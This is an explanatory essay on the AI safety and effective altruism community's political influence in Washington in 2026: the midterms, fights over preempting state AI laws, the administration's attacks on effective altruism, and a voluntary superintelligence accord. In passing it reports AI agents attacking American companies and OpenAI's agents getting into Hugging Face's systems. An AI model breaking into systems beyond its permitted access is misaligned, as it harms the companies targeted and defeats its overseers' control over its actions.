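Both networks then mostly stayed out of contested races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. The main exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to the group spent $4.8 million on Republican senator Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Brockman had already backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites the *New York Times*.

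Democrats won both houses of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the key results to anger about AI data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Carson, one of Public First's leaders, told Politico that AI safety would be a test for candidates in 2028. But several Republicans backed by Public First lost too. A swing against Republicans explains these defeats better than either side's position on AI does.

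Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who won the San Francisco seat held by Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of his SB 1047. He now wants federal safety standards, independent checks that companies meet them, and fines for those that don't, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Wiener was a well-known local politician and might well have won without the money. But the people who invited him to dinner in San Francisco probably influenced what he will work on in Washington. He may turn out to be the community's most useful local connection in federal politics, though he will be a new member in a House of 435.

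### The fight over state laws

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. The community had its clearest legislative success in the states, so preemption could undo much of it. The main attempts so far are:

- **July 2025:** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
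- **November 2025:** Republicans in Congress tried to revive the idea, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
- **December 2025:** Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
- **March 2026:** The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
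- **July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. Later that month two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act.

The executive actions are not statutes, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can use them to cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). They may still have frightened Colorado's lawmakers, who replaced the state's AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original.

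The FRONTIER Act is a more serious proposal because it offers something in return. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which laws in California, New York and Illinois already cover. But it would also create national duties in all three areas and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. None of the three state laws allows for such a suspension. Someone who cared only about catastrophes might reasonably accept the trade if they expected the Commerce Secretary to use the power.

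In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that states could not respond to new risks in the meantime, and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies need consistent rules across the country and that conflicting ones hurt small businesses most.

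After the midterms Trahan changed sides on whether federal rules should override stricter state laws. Her outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to this. If Trump vetoed such a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In early December 2026 no federal law yet overrode the states' AI rules, and the new Congress seemed more likely to protect those rules than to remove them.

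The community deserves little credit for that, since almost the entire Senate voted against the ten-year ban and opponents of preemption range from privacy lawyers to Utah Republicans. Its influence is easier to see in the text of the FRONTIER Act, which would make developers follow a written safety framework of the kind ARC Evals proposed in 2023. If the bill passes, its content will have come partly from that proposal, regardless of who secures the votes.

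### The attacks of September 2026

In mid-September, after Dario Amodei's essay and similar calls from other AI executives for a slower pace, the administration began attacking effective altruism. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a senior official there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" seeking rules that would hold America back, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

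A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). It said that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", and it named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of the movement's network. A section on their family and professional ties was called "The Anthropic knot".

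Dario Amodei has family ties to effective altruism but denies belonging to the movement. AFP, however, describes him as a key figure in its early days. The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without linking any of them directly to him. Some effective altruists care about the welfare of shrimp, but that has no bearing on whether an AI agent can break into someone else's computers.

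The administration also argues that slowing down would let China win the race to build advanced AI. Nolan and Forlini add that officials feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market, and that attacking effective altruism was a way to discredit wider worries about AI before Congress acted on them.

### Unelected influence

In 2023, researchers and ethics experts were making a better argument against the community's role in Washington. A few rich, unelected donors pay for fellows who brief Congress, think tanks that testify to it and charities that help write bills. The people they pay often share a view of AI. A senator who hears the same warning from a fellow, a RAND researcher and a charity may think three independent sources agree, without knowing that one foundation funds them all.

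Focusing on extinction can crowd out other concerns. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest. If it used that chance to address the risk of extinction, it would neglect the harm that AI already does. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that licensing would also protect the biggest companies, including two with ties to Open Philanthropy.

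Some of the complaints about secrecy were fair. Alstott asked people to keep his licensing proposal off the public internet; RAND said this was because the proposal was not final. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from, and called for full disclosure. But many of the fellows' placements were not secret, since Politico found them on Horizon's own website.

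Open Philanthropy answered that it also funded people who did not share its fears about catastrophe. It argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said government should employ its own experts, partly so that company lobbyists don't overpower it. He hoped that fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

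These replies answer the charge of greed better than the charge of undue power. Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, which makes it hard to believe that the network was working only for Anthropic's profits. But a donor with no financial interest can still have too much influence. Elected politicians do choose whether to take a fellow or follow the advice, and Sacks and the donors to Leading the Future are also rich people with no elected office. This makes the community's methods normal for Washington, but that justifies them only to someone who thinks Washington works well. Telling an office who ultimately pays its fellow would be easy and would answer part of the objection.

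In November 2026 the heads of two EA organisations spoke to AFP about the newer attacks. Robinson said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that he wanted to use the attention to explain them better, the Khaleej Times reported. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it good that effective altruism had no leader, even if its story sometimes went untold. He also said the movement was now large enough that it was "actually really influencing the world". But if a movement has that much influence and no leader, it is hard to know whom to hold responsible for how it uses that influence.

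In a column whose title calls Trump's war on effective altruism mistaken, Peter Singer cited the Ipsos poll on slowing AI down. The poll shows that worry about AI has spread far beyond the movement. This doesn't refute the complaint about donors, since a small group can have undue influence even when most people agree with it.

### What Trump signed

On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On 29 September he signed an accord on "super intelligence" with six technology companies, including Anthropic. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President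 JD Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury Secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls by the end of January. Each company also "will aim" to have an independent board committee finish reviewing its compliance with the accord by then.

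None of this slows AI development, so Trump has not changed his mind about Amodei's main request. But the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Trump would have had no need for these controls if he thought every risk was a hoax. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, though no court can punish a company that misses the dates.

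The summer's incidents probably did more than the community to bring about the accord. Any administration would find it hard to do nothing after AI agents had attacked American companies, especially five weeks before an election. The companies also had a reason to sign, since a voluntary accord might delay a compulsory law. The community had argued for outside checks long before the incidents, and may have made auditors an obvious thing to ask for. No published evidence shows that anyone from the community helped write the accord.

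Public worry also put pressure on the White House. In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

These figures don't all measure the same worry. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, and a person who votes against a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills. People who fear for their jobs may want different rules from people who fear extinction. Effective altruists and rationalists had warned of extinction for years without convincing most of the public, so chatbots and hacking agents probably did more to spread the fear. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the EA conference in New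 York, thought that nobody would take the danger seriously even now without the early campaigners. He may be partly right, because the campaigners gave journalists and politicians a ready explanation of what the incidents might mean.

Congress has become more willing to act on AI since the election. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Lau and colleagues. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new agency exists. House leaders of both parties also support tighter limits on chip exports, which many effective altruists have long wanted. But the recent push for those limits came after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and it might have happened without the movement.

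### Whether Silicon Valley has become a handicap

Some people around Trump do hold California against the community. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, the White House advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". According to the two reporters, the White House and its allies think Anthropic employs too many Biden-era liberals, Democrats and "strange Californians".

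But California can't be the main problem. Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters there, and Trump gets on well enough with Huang to have pressed Nvidia's board to give him his job back. Anthropic differs from them in its warnings about AI, its staff's politics and its earlier disputes with the administration. If the company were in Boston, the memo could have been about strange academics instead. Anthropic also signed the accord five days after the memo became public, so neither the memo nor the company's location had kept it out.

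Democrats have a different objection to Silicon Valley: its wealth. They won in November partly by running against technology billionaires, and some have promised investigations. Effective altruism gets its money from Facebook and, increasingly, Anthropic, so it will struggle to present itself as an outsider in that fight. One Democratic donor told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous, though his investment in an AI company gave him his own reasons to dislike them. Still, Democratic voters in Manhattan and San Francisco chose candidates who wanted AI safety rules, so they can support the policy even if they dislike its donors.

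Closeness to the laboratories therefore probably reduces the community's influence in Washington, mostly with this White House. This negative effect of location seems small, because critics object more to the community's money and beliefs than to its location, and would do so wherever it lived. In 2023 they complained about its fellows and think tanks in Washington.

People can also bring the movement's ideas to Washington without being publicly identified with it. A Horizon fellow in a Republican office serves as an expert on chips or biosecurity, and the source of the fellow's funding is incidental to that role. Nine Republican offices had accepted a fellow before the attacks began. The attacks may make other Republican offices more reluctant, because a senator who wants Trump's support now has to consider how a fellow's funding would look in a memo.
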